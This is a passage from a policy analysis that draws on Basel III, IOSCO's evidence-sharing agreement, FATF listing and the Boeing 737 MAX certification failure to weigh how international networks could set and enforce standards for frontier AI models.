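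The proposed body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices and certify auditors. Its founders were still debating whether it should test models itself or leave that to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them thought had too few resources. At the end of September the project had not announced a chief executive or settled its membership rules. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

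Supporters have a reasonable case because the companies understand the models, can pay for testing and can start before Congress acts. Common rules for auditors and incident reports would improve on promises that each company interprets for itself. A national regulator could later make the standards compulsory.

The comparison with FINRA is weak, though. Firms fund FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and must approve its rules. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. Industry would also fund the planned authority, but no government agency would supervise it, and its founders could presumably leave if a rule became too burdensome.

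The authority would also set the benchmarks for which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round but could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could shut out rivals, especially open-source developers, by setting requirements those rivals had no part in writing.

Some of the possible leaders have held roles in both industry and government. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and advised the White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026, and by September the three companies had reportedly approached him about the chief executive's job, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advised the government's testing centre. Neither case shows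 improper influence, but both suggest that only a small group of people moves between these jobs.

An international network might adopt the authority's standards because no others were ready. Regulators would then negotiate from a text that three of the regulated companies had written, and developers would already have built their procedures around it. The Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an American body that industry funds. Their reluctance would keep out the authority's standards only if they had a workable alternative.

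Disagreement within the industry does not guarantee stricter rules either. Small banks opposed large banks over Basel II and lost. In AI, Meta and Nvidia opposed a government role that the three laboratories had wanted, and the plan stalled. Companies that want no regulation have the easier task while no rule exists, because they only have to prevent one from being adopted.

### Safeguards against capture

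Regulators can publish the comments they receive, as the Basel Committee does, so that outsiders can compare what firms wanted with what they got. Researchers such as Commain have done so. Publishing comments did not give small lenders much influence. In April 2010 associations representing 54,000 credit unions and 5,000 American community banks urged the Committee to rely less on internal models, but according to Lall, the Committee had decided almost a year earlier to keep them. A network of AI regulators should therefore publish its agenda and its meetings with companies from the first working group onward. Even then, as the study of national champions shows, each regulator can learn from the comments which rules its own firms dislike.

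Cooling-off periods bar officials from taking industry jobs for a time after they leave. Lall gives examples of such moves, including that of Roger Ferguson, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve who sat on the IIF's board during the Basel III talks. But the statistical evidence from Haselmann and colleagues concerns people who worked at banks before becoming regulators, and a ban on later jobs would not affect them. Keeping officials out of decisions about a former employer would be more useful. Long bans could also discourage the few people able to test advanced models from joining a public institute.

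Experience in finance gives some support to independent funding. The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares developers who pay their evaluators with the bond issuers who paid credit rating agencies before 2008. It calls for non-industry money to pay for defining what counts as safe, while companies pay for shared testing tools. The comparison applies best to auditors who compete for customers, because a developer could choose the most lenient one. For a single official tester, a compulsory levy might work nearly as well as public money if no company could withhold its share.

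Seats for outside experts can help if the experts have enough information and staff to challenge the companies. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, though critics worry that public members can acquire conflicts of interest. TNI's *Banking on Public Power*, an advocacy essay, points out that policymakers themselves chose the IIF as their main partner. It recommends building a coalition of think tanks and financial institutions that could offer advice as good as the IIF's. The evidence for adding outside experts is mostly indirect, but the remedy addresses regulators' dependence on the companies for information, which publishing comments does not.

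Political attention had a clearer effect on Basel. After Lehman Brothers collapsed, the G20 leaders demanded higher capital, a leverage ratio and liquidity rules, and the Committee proposed them by December 2009. Dallara complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda". Lall argues that the banks regained influence in 2010, when economies recovered and the details went back to the Committee. That June, the IIF predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the largest advanced economies by 3.1 percent. The regulators' study, published in August, estimated a loss of 0.38 percent. A month later, the regulators still chose a minimum capital requirement that economists at the Bank of England later described as less than half of what was needed.

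## Whether members keep standards that no treaty binds them to

No court can make a member of the Basel Committee adopt or keep a standard, and Verdier expects members to gradually depart from standards that cost their own firms money. Basel III is now old enough to test that prediction, and so is the agreement to share evidence that securities regulators have run since 2002.

### The Basel Committee's peer reviews

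The Committee's peer reviewers give each component of a member's rules one of four grades (compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant) and then set an overall grade. A country is "largely compliant" overall if it misses only minor provisions and the gaps have little effect on financial stability or on competition between countries' banks. It can be "materially non-compliant" if it misses key provisions.

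The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (December 2014) found the EU materially non-compliant overall. EU rules met all the minimum requirements on eight of the 14 components and most of them on another four. The rules on internal models for credit risk received a lower grade, mainly because of how they treated loans to small businesses, companies and governments. The lowest grade went to a rule on derivatives. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the risk that a derivative will lose value because the other party to it becomes less creditworthy. The EU had exempted certain derivatives from this requirement, known as the CVA charge.

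The same day, the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* graded American rules "largely compliant" overall. Two of their 13 components, on securitised debt and on the standard method for trading risk, were materially non-compliant, according to Mondaq's *The Basel Committee Issues Report Assessing the US Implementation*. The Committee had found every other jurisdiction reviewed by then compliant except the EU, which the Brussels think tank Bruegel criticised in *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*. The two lowest grades therefore went to the United States and the EU, the members with the largest financial markets.

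Members corrected many of the faults. Risk.net's *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* counted 98 flaws in national versions of Basel III and reported that the authorities had dealt with most of them, though some countries were "dragging their feet". The rating agency Fitch warned that the EU would have to amend its main regulation on bank capital to fix all its major faults, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). The EU has since rewritten that regulation but still exempts derivatives with many corporate customers. Peer review seems to work well when a government has no strong reason to defend a departure from the standard.

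The reviews also examine only the text of rules for internationally active banks, not how supervisors apply them, so they could not have found that German banks' models understated defaults. Their grades can go out of date. The Committee reviewed the American version of the 30-day liquidity rule in 2017, two years before US regulators introduced the exemption that still covered Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in 2023.

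### The last part of Basel III

The Committee completed Basel III with new formulas for the risks of lending, trading and operational failures, and with the limit on how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Members were supposed to apply these rules from 1 January 2023. According to the Committee, about 80 percent of the 27 member jurisdictions had the new lending rules and the limit on models in effect by the end of September 2025. Nearly 70 percent had the revised credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge in effect, and nearly 40 percent had the trading-risk rules in effect.

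Only about a third of members had every revised Basel III standard in place, and India and Turkey had none in full effect, Risk.net reported in *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. But no major member has renounced Basel III. The Basel Committee reported that the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee it unanimously reaffirmed in May 2025 that they expected members to implement the standards. In March 2026 they said that about 75 percent of jurisdictions had implemented them or soon would, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026).

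The United States has changed its plans the most. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed a version stricter than most banks had expected, and the largest banks campaigned hard against it. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version in a September 2024 speech, but the agencies never formally proposed it. The agencies, under leaders appointed by President Trump, issued a new proposal on 19 March 2026.

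| Date | Plan | Change in required common equity |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First proposal | +16% for all affected banks, +19% for the biggest |
| September 2024 | Barr's milder version | +9% for the biggest |
| March 2026 | New proposal, Basel rules alone | +1.4% for the largest and most international banks |
| March 2026 | Basel rules and a lower surcharge on the biggest banks | −2.4% for the same group |
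| March 2026 | All of this and easier stress tests | −4.8% for the same group |

The 16 percent figure comes from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and the 19 and 9 percent figures come from Banking Dive. Federal Reserve staff estimated the 2.4 percent cut (Federal Reserve, 2026). The larger 4.8 percent cut, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell quotes from the agencies, includes changes to the annual stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve's board adopted its stress-test reforms by six votes to one in September 2026 (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) also counts a looser leverage rule and puts the total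 cut for the largest banks at 6 percent, using a slightly broader definition of capital.

Much of this cut does not breach Basel III. The United States calculates the surcharge on its biggest banks by two methods, the Basel Committee's and a stricter one of its own, and applies whichever gives the higher figure. The proposal loosens the American method. The new leverage rule lowered the minimum for these banks' parent companies from 5 percent to the Basel III level, which is 3 percent plus half of the surcharge as calculated by the Committee's method. Both changes reduce what American regulators had added to the Basel standard. The Basel minimum may have helped to stop them from cutting further, though they may not have wanted to.

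Other parts of the proposal do fall below the agreed text. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), banks would not have to hold CVA capital for derivatives with their clients. A similar exemption earned the EU its lowest grade. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), Barr supported many of the provisions but voted against all three parts of the package. Banking Dive reported that he counted more than 20 "material downward deviations" and feared a "race to the bottom" among countries. The proposal is stricter than Basel III in one respect, though, because it would stop the largest American banks from using their own models to set capital for loans.

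The agencies expect capital in the banking system to fall modestly but remain well above its level before the financial crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). The rules were still not final on 1 December 2026, when Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, Reuters, 2026). That would be almost four years after the Committee's deadline.

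The American delay led other members to delay too. The EU applied most of the package from January 2025 but put off the trading-risk rules to January 2026 and then to January 2027. Both times the European Commission said it did not want European banks to face the rules before their American competitors did. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority planned to start in January 2025 and has moved the date three times, most recently to January 2027, so that it could see what the United States would do. Banks that use their own models for trading risk have until January 2028 to meet the new requirements for them. The Authority expects the whole package to raise capital requirements for major British banks by less than 1 percent.

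Large European and American banks compete for much of the same trading business, so a trading rule hurts a country more when its rivals have not adopted it. This probably explains why members applied the lending rules much sooner, although the trading rules are also harder for banks to implement. The EU and Britain wrote their rules and then waited for the United States. Countries in a stag hunt, where each gains from cooperating only if the others do too, behave this way when they doubt that the largest country will cooperate.

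### Evidence-sharing among securities regulators

A regulator investigating fraud often needs bank or trading records from a country where it has no power to demand them. Under IOSCO's Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding, the regulator in that country obtains the records and passes them on. The agreement is not a treaty, and a signatory cannot be taken to court for refusing a request.

A regulator must pass a legal examination before it can sign. According to IOSCO's annual report for 2024, seven verification teams examine whether applicants meet the requirements and report to a screening group, which makes a recommendation to the body that decides. Applicants can also submit draft legislation for a preliminary opinion. An applicant that fails goes on a separate list, Appendix B, if it formally commits to seeking the legal changes it needs. Basel Committee members promise to adopt a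 standard and then try to get it into law, whereas IOSCO requires the law to be in place first, so there are fewer promises that regulators could break.

By the end of 2024, 130 of the 157 eligible regulators had signed the agreement. IOSCO's 2026 work plan gives the total as 131, and Mondo Visione reported that Belize was the latest to join when the agreement's members met this year. Signatories exchanged information 6,359 times in 2024, up from 526 in 2006. These figures show that regulators rely on the agreement, but they do not measure how often a signatory refused a request or answered too late to help.

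Many members joined only under pressure. In 2010 IOSCO asked all of them to apply by 1 January 2013. After the deadline it published the names of those that had not signed, and a resolution by IOSCO (2013) set out penalties for the 28 members still outside:

- From September 2013 they could not nominate anyone for a leadership position.
- At the end of March 2014 IOSCO would ask their officials to give up any leadership positions they held.
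- At the end of June 2014 they would lose their places on policy committees.
- At the end of September 2014 they would lose their votes.

IOSCO also offered them technical help and political support. It asked other members to consider taking precautions when they authorised or supervised firms from those countries. Investment Executive reported that some already did so, citing a condition Hong Kong placed on foreign companies seeking a stock market listing there.

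Mondo Visione reported that the hundredth regulator signed in January 2014, when 25 members had yet to sign. By the end of 2024, only seven ordinary members had not signed. The penalties and the assistance probably both helped, and many countries simply needed time to change their laws.

IOSCO's original agreement suits a network because countries gain from taking part. A regulator that helps others can expect help with its own cases, and the others can offer less help to one that stays out. A country that lowers its bank capital rules, by contrast, still benefits from the strictness of everyone else's. IOSCO has had more trouble with an enhanced agreement, introduced in 2017, that requires additional enforcement powers. Only 32 jurisdictions had applied by the end of 2024, and IOSCO set up a working group to find out why applications were slower than it had expected. It also did not adopt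 a handbook with timeframes for dealing with signatories that break the original agreement until 2024.

### What pushed states to comply

States faced several kinds of pressure at once after the financial crisis. In April 2009 the G20 leaders asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) for ways to make countries follow standards on cooperation and supervision. According to the FSB's *Initiative on Cooperation and Information Exchange*, the Board chose about 60 financially important jurisdictions and judged them by detailed IMF and World Bank assessments and by whether they had signed IOSCO's agreement. Teams of specialists then held confidential talks with those that fell short.

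The Board began publishing the results in November 2011. By December 2014, 46 of the 60 jurisdictions had shown that they followed the standards well enough, and 13 were making the changes it had recommended. Only Venezuela had refused to talk. The Board called it non-cooperative and advised financial institutions to be careful when doing business there. Some of the 46 already met the standards in 2010, so the results do not show how many had changed anything because of the initiative.

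The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the informal body that combats money laundering, uses lists more aggressively. Its assessors review a country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious weaknesses goes on the "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) contains the grey list as of 19 June. A separate "black list" names the countries with the worst failings, and FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against them. Banks elsewhere tend to check customers from listed countries more closely, which makes trade and investment more expensive. FATF therefore needs no power over a government, as long as private banks take its list seriously. The grey list is not limited to small countries. Turkey and South Africa, both G20 members, have each spent more than two years on it, though the United States has never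 been on it.

| Lever | Use in finance | AI counterpart | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | EU rules for American hedge fund managers; Hong Kong's condition on listings | Permission to sell AI services in a large market | The EU, the United States, China and other large markets |
| Access to supplies | Little used for these standards | Advanced chips and cloud computing | Mainly the United States, with some control by the Netherlands and Taiwan over chip production |
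| Public listing | The Task Force's grey and black lists; the FSB's list | None | Nobody yet, though a network of regulators could publish one |
| G20 pressure | Demands for Basel III and for cooperation between supervisors | The G20 could make similar demands | Its members' leaders, by consensus |
| Investors' expectations | Demand for capital ratios that investors can compare | Demands from developers' investors, insurers and business customers | No single body |
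| IMF assessments | Detailed reports on national supervision | No regular grading of how countries supervise frontier developers | Nobody yet |

Market access is the most promising of these for AI, because a regulator can use it without waiting for an international body to form. The EU already places duties on companies that offer the most capable models there. A developer could keep its best model out of Europe, but it would lose many paying customers. However, market access puts pressure on the company, and its home government may take the company's side, as the US State Department did in its dealings with Britain over Grok.

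Restricting access to chips and cloud computing would give more control over what developers can build. American companies design most of the advanced chips and run the largest cloud services, and the United States already restricts chip exports. It could allow a country's developers to buy chips only if that country supervises them properly. But most of the leading developers are American, and the United States cannot be expected to deny them chips because its own supervision is inadequate. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. Either could in principle put pressure on the United States, but both depend on it for their security.

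A public list would work only if somebody acted on it. Cloud providers and large business customers could demand more evidence of safety from developers in a listed country, much as banks ask more questions of customers from countries on the grey list. They would probably do so only if regulators required it or they feared being held responsible for harm. A list would also need assessors whom governments trusted, and AI has no equivalent of the IMF's staff, who have assessed countries' financial supervision for decades.

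Investors may not press AI developers to keep voluntary standards as strongly as they press banks. Fitch thought full compliance with Basel would help restore investors' confidence in banks' risk weights, and a bank that investors don't trust may find it hard to borrow. Investors in AI developers also want to avoid a disaster, but they profit if their company gets ahead, and much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on others. The G20 is another possible source of pressure, but its demands had force in 2009 because a crisis had just hurt nearly all its members. Both the United States and China belong to it, so it is a good place for an AI agreement, but either country could block one.

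### How well Verdier's prediction fits

Verdier's theory explains much of the pattern. Members have kept the agreement to share evidence, which benefits each of them. They delayed the trading-risk rules, which cost a country more if its competitors wait. The EU kept its derivatives exemption despite the worst possible grade, and the United States now proposes a similar one. Regulators also put far more pressure on Venezuela and the countries outside IOSCO's agreement than on the two largest members of the Basel Committee.

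The theory fits the main capital standard less well, because the record there is better described as erosion than as the breakdown Verdier expects. Members still apply the core of Basel III about 16 years after they agreed on it, and they have corrected most of the flaws that reviewers found. Even the American proposal would cut requirements for the largest banks by a few percent, and those requirements have risen by many times that amount since 2008.

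The network is only partly responsible for banks' higher capital since 2008. Many supervisors wanted their banks to hold more after the crisis anyway, and investors would probably have punished a large bank that returned to its old ratios. Most banks also hold more than the minimum, so the standard may not be what keeps their capital up. The United States started cutting its capital requirements only recently, as the crisis receded from memory, which is when Verdier would expect the trouble to begin. If the EU and Britain respond by weakening their own rules, his prediction will look much stronger. The Committee plans to publish its next reviews of American and EU rules in 2027 and 2029.

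The record suggests that AI regulators should start by agreeing to share incident reports and test results, because they can exclude a regulator that contributes nothing. IOSCO's entry test would also be worth copying, since it made many governments give their regulators new powers before those regulators joined. Few AI safety institutes could pass such a test today, because most cannot compel a developer to hand over information. But as with the trading-risk standard, governments would be tempted to wait for the United States to apply a common rule that delayed new models.

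## Whether one regulator can rely on another's approval

Even if AI regulators agreed on a standard and kept it, they would have to decide whether each new model met it. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so regulators elsewhere would have to trust the home government's testers or repeat their tests. Aviation authorities have faced this choice for decades and usually accept most of each other's work. That reliance failed badly in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

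### How authorities approve a foreign aircraft

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, an aviation authority has to certify its design. The authority in the manufacturer's country does this in depth. This is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. An importing country's authority then makes a lighter check, called validation, and issues its own approval. The FAA's *Order 8110.52* sets out the duties of both authorities and the manufacturer.

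Bilateral agreements determine how much of a design the importing authority re-examines. Under EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2015), which governed the European validation of the 737 MAX, EASA's engineers concentrated on new features, places where compliance was hard to show, and differences between European and American rules. A revision signed in September 2017 let each side accept more of the other's approvals without any technical involvement, according to ISHN's *US, Europe update aviation safety agreement*. Where the validating authority wanted to be involved, Aviation Today (2017) reported, the two would agree on a work plan, and both would check samples of work to see that they were following the agreement.

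The American, European, Canadian and Brazilian aviation authorities coordinate through the Certification Management Team. All four have large manufacturers at home, so each certifies its own companies' aircraft and validates the others'. An authority that delays a partner's aircraft without good reason can expect the same in return. Most members of an AI network would lack that leverage because they have no frontier developer.

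### Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities

European countries first tried to share this work through an informal network, the Joint Aviation Authorities, which grew out of a group formed in 1970. It wrote common codes and sent joint teams to examine new aircraft, but it had no legal powers. Each national authority still issued its own certificate and could add its own conditions, and each country put the common codes into law in its own way and on its own schedule. A manufacturer could therefore pass the joint examination and still face different requirements in different countries.

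The European Union created EASA by regulation in 2002. The agency began work the following year and could issue a single certificate valid in every member state. The Joint Aviation Authorities, the network it replaced, closed in 2009. Supporters of a treaty can fairly cite this as a case where members came to need more than a network. However, the EU already had a legislature and a court that could make an agency's decisions binding, and no global equivalents exist. EASA's legal powers also did not help it find the fault in the 737 MAX.

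### What foreign authorities did not know about the 737 MAX

In June 2012 Boeing asked both the FAA and EASA to approve the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an aircraft dating from the 1960s. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor and needed new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to meet handling rules. MCAS could lower the nose automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a false reading could cause it to push the nose down repeatedly.

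The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. After two crashes, the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the fullest account of what the FAA missed. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US accident investigation board, led the review's team of 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's.

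*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) notes that American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own staff, and that Congress had encouraged it to do so. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. At first the FAA let the unit accept about 40 percent of the plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules. It delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents on MCAS that it had originally kept for itself. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

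Boeing had designed its MCAS software for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing without updating all the certification documents. In early 2016, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for pilots. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds, during which the stabiliser would move little more than one degree. The reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind this assumption.

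The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, to judge it independently. If the FAA's specialists had fully understood the system, they would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the controls pilots use to raise the nose.

Foreign authorities knew even less. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to the agency as either new or critical. EASA had examined the features it knew were new, such as the engines, cockpit displays and electronically controlled wing spoilers.

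Canada came closer to finding the problem. David Turnbull, Transport Canada's director of aircraft certification, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had asked about MCAS during their validation in 2016, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. They also wrote a "concern paper" because they did not fully understand how Boeing had shown that the aircraft met the basic rule on stalling. MCAS was one of the systems involved. In other testimony on openparliament.ca, Turnbull said the paper was a query and did not raise a safety issue. His colleague Nicholas Robinson denied that Canada had been a rubber stamp and blamed Boeing, which he said had withheld the full extent of MCAS from the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes a more complicated failure, in which some FAA staff knew about MCAS but the details reached separate groups piecemeal.

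A validating authority that depends on the home regulator's knowledge will tend to miss what that regulator misses. A more thorough foreign review might have found the fault, since the Canadians were already asking about the right part of the aircraft. But they would have needed the complete safety analysis and enough time to follow up on an unsatisfactory answer.

### Two crashes and the groundings

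A 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to repeated nose-down commands, and EASA adopted it the same day. On 19 November, Transport Canada and the FAA signed a plan to reduce or eliminate in-depth technical work by the validating authority, depending on the level of risk. A Canadian MP later asked officials whether signing it had been a mistake.

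On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from two MAX crashes to 346. Transport Canada asked for and received the FAA's full analysis only after this second crash, Robinson testified. On 11 March China told its airlines to stop flying the aircraft, while the FAA sent other countries a notice about planned changes to MCAS. EASA suspended MAX flights on 12 March, including foreign airlines' flights into Europe. Canada and the United States followed on 13 March.

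The regulator with the best access to the manufacturer was therefore among the last of these to act. China and the EU could act without its permission and without proving exactly what was wrong with the design. EASA acted on technical evidence that the two crashes had similar causes. This right to refuse probably protected passengers more that week than sharing information had in the previous four months.

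### Europe's own review

EASA then declined to accept the FAA's judgement on when the aircraft could fly again. City AM's *Boeing 737 Max* reported that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, described four conditions to the European Parliament in September 2019. EASA would not delegate the decision, it would carry out its own broader design review, the causes of both crashes had to be sufficiently understood, and crews needed adequate training. When EASA declared the conditions met in January 2021, Wings Magazine described the first one differently, as a requirement that EASA approve Boeing's design changes and make them compulsory.

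The work took more than 20 months. EASA audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer, and its own pilots flew the simulator. Some of their results did not match the predictions in Boeing's documents. The wider review of the controls also found that damage to one bundle of wires could move the stabiliser without a command. The original certification should have eliminated this risk, and Boeing had to separate the wires.

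The European conditions were nevertheless almost the same as the American ones. Aviation Today (2021) found two exceptions: EASA explicitly allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that shakes the control column, and restricted certain high-precision approaches. Europe cleared the aircraft about ten weeks after the United States. The conditions were probably similar because the foreign authorities had already influenced the American ones, rather than because the separate review was largely unnecessary. EASA worked on the design changes with the FAA, and Transport Canada says its experts were "instrumental" in them. Both agencies have an interest in claiming credit, but the later changes to the 737 MAX 10 support their accounts.

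Even this review was not wholly independent. EASA's pilots had limited access to Boeing's simulator during the pandemic, so the agency relied partly on other authorities in the Certification Management Team to test one kind of failure, and planned to finish its own tests later. This seems sensible, because EASA knew which testing it had not done itself and who had done it.

### What changed after the crashes

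In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), a US House committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to Senator Cantwell's office, the Act stops the FAA from delegating certain safety-critical tasks and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information; violations can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* reports that the Act keeps delegation but requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it. The Act also protects whistleblowers and authorises more than $75 million for the FAA's technical staff.

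Other authorities became less willing to rely on the FAA's approvals. Ky had predicted in AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) that they would want a second opinion, and in January 2021 he told the European Parliament that EASA had stopped reducing its involvement in American projects. The change has been selective. EASA keeps a list of subjects that deserve close attention when it validates large American aircraft, and the December 2025 version added guidance on system safety (EASA, 2025). The FAA has a matching list for European aircraft. The two authorities have also agreed to rely on each other more for lower-risk projects so that they can concentrate on innovative and higher-risk ones.

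Canada and Europe did not simply follow the FAA in approving the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft. EASA had asked for a more reliable way of measuring the angle to the airflow, which Boeing was to build into the MAX 10 and later fit to MAX aircraft already in service. The FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026 (Associated Press, *U.S. aviation regulator approves long-delayed 737 Max 10 for service*, 2026), and its approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). On 2 December, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reported that Transport Canada had still been making its own test flights in recent weeks and expected to finish early in 2027.

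### Certification as a trade threat

Using the right to refuse can also provoke retaliation. On 29 January 2026 President Trump accused Canada of illegally refusing to certify four business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. He said the United States was "decertifying" all Canadian-made aircraft until Canada approved the Gulfstream jets, and threatened a 50 percent tariff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026). American owners had 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft in service at the time, according to *Trump says US decertifying Bombardier Global Express until Canada certifies Gulfstream* (2026).

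ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to decertify Canadian aircraft* pointed out that the president has no direct legal mandate to decertify aircraft, because that is the FAA's job. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026) reported that Canada's transport minister said he did not interfere in certification, though he had been in touch with the manufacturers. Two weeks after Trump's threat, the head of the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier expected Canada to approve the Gulfstream jets soon.

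The FAA and EASA had both certified one of the four jets, the G800, the previous April. Canada may have had a safety reason to take longer, or it may just have been slow. But after such a threat, outsiders find it hard to tell whether an approval is a technical judgement. In September Trump threatened Bombardier again, over a demand that had nothing to do with safety. He threatened to ban sales of its planes unless it built them in the United States, according to the Associated Press' *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier despite its extensive U.S. footprint* (2026).

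### Relying on another country's AI tests

Aviation regulators' reliance on each other's approvals has a good record overall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the world average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, though mutual recognition is only one of many possible reasons for that rate. Having every member of an AI network repeat every test would be wasteful, and most members would lack the staff. But aviation authorities learned to trust each other through decades of shared rules and experience with each other's work, which AI testers do not yet have.

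The 737 MAX case suggests that members should ask for the evidence behind an approval as well as the result. They would need to know which tests the home government ran itself, which it left to the developer, and what the developer changed afterwards. An AI developer can train a model further or give it new tools after the testers have finished, much as Boeing extended MCAS. Members should also be able to question the developer directly, so that they don't all miss something the home government failed to understand.

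Other governments could divide up the work of repeating the home government's tests, as EASA did with its partners on a small scale. Each might choose one subject, such as cyberattacks, and rerun the most important tests on it. They would have little time, since Demis Hassabis's plan would give testers at most 30 days before a model's release, whereas EASA spent 20 months reviewing the 737 MAX. The home government might also share detailed results on biological weapons or cyberattacks only with close allies, because the results themselves could be dangerous. By contrast, aviation authorities mainly have to protect commercial secrets and accident investigations.

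A member that cannot see the evidence, or is not satisfied by it, should be able to withhold its own approval and suspend a model already on sale. But these powers would protect a country less than they do in aviation. Grounding an aircraft keeps it from crashing in European airspace, but criminals elsewhere could still use a model barred from Europe to attack European companies. Foreign regulators therefore have more reason to seek a say before the first release, when the home government decides whether the model is safe enough.

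Smaller countries would find it risky to refuse alone, as the threats against Canada show. In March 2019, China, the EU and Canada all grounded the 737 MAX within three days, and the United States joined them instead of retaliating. But two crashes had already made the danger obvious. AI regulators might have to refuse a model before anyone has been hurt, based on test results that its home government disputes.

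## What powers AI regulators and institutes hold over developers

A regulator can refuse a model only if the law lets it. Members of the Basel Committee can turn a common standard into orders to individual banks because each member already has legal power over the banks in its country. By contrast, most public bodies that test frontier AI models can only ask developers to cooperate. By December 2026 there were two main exceptions. The European Commission had gained powers over general-purpose models in August, and the US government had used export controls in June to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

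### What a bank supervisor can do

A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, and its supervisor can attach conditions to the licence or withdraw it. The supervisor's other powers vary by country, but they usually include these:

- It can demand data. Banks file regular returns on their capital, loans and cash, and must answer further questions.
- It can inspect the bank. American supervisors station examiners permanently at the largest ones.
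- It can raise one bank's capital requirement above the common minimum.
- It can stop dividends, as supervisors in several countries did in 2020.
- It can remove managers. British regulators also vet senior managers before they start work.
- It can close the bank, as the West German authorities did with Herstatt.

American law requires supervisors to use some of these powers as a bank's capital falls below set levels. They must restrict its dividends and growth, and once its tangible equity drops to 2 percent of its assets, they generally have 90 days to hand it to a receiver. Supervisors rarely need to go that far, because banks know that ignoring a private request may lead to harsher measures.

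### The AI bodies compared

None of the AI laws below requires a developer to get a licence before it trains a model.

| Body | Legal basis | Access to models | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Can demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
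| UK AI Security Institute | No statute of its own | Voluntary, often before release | None |
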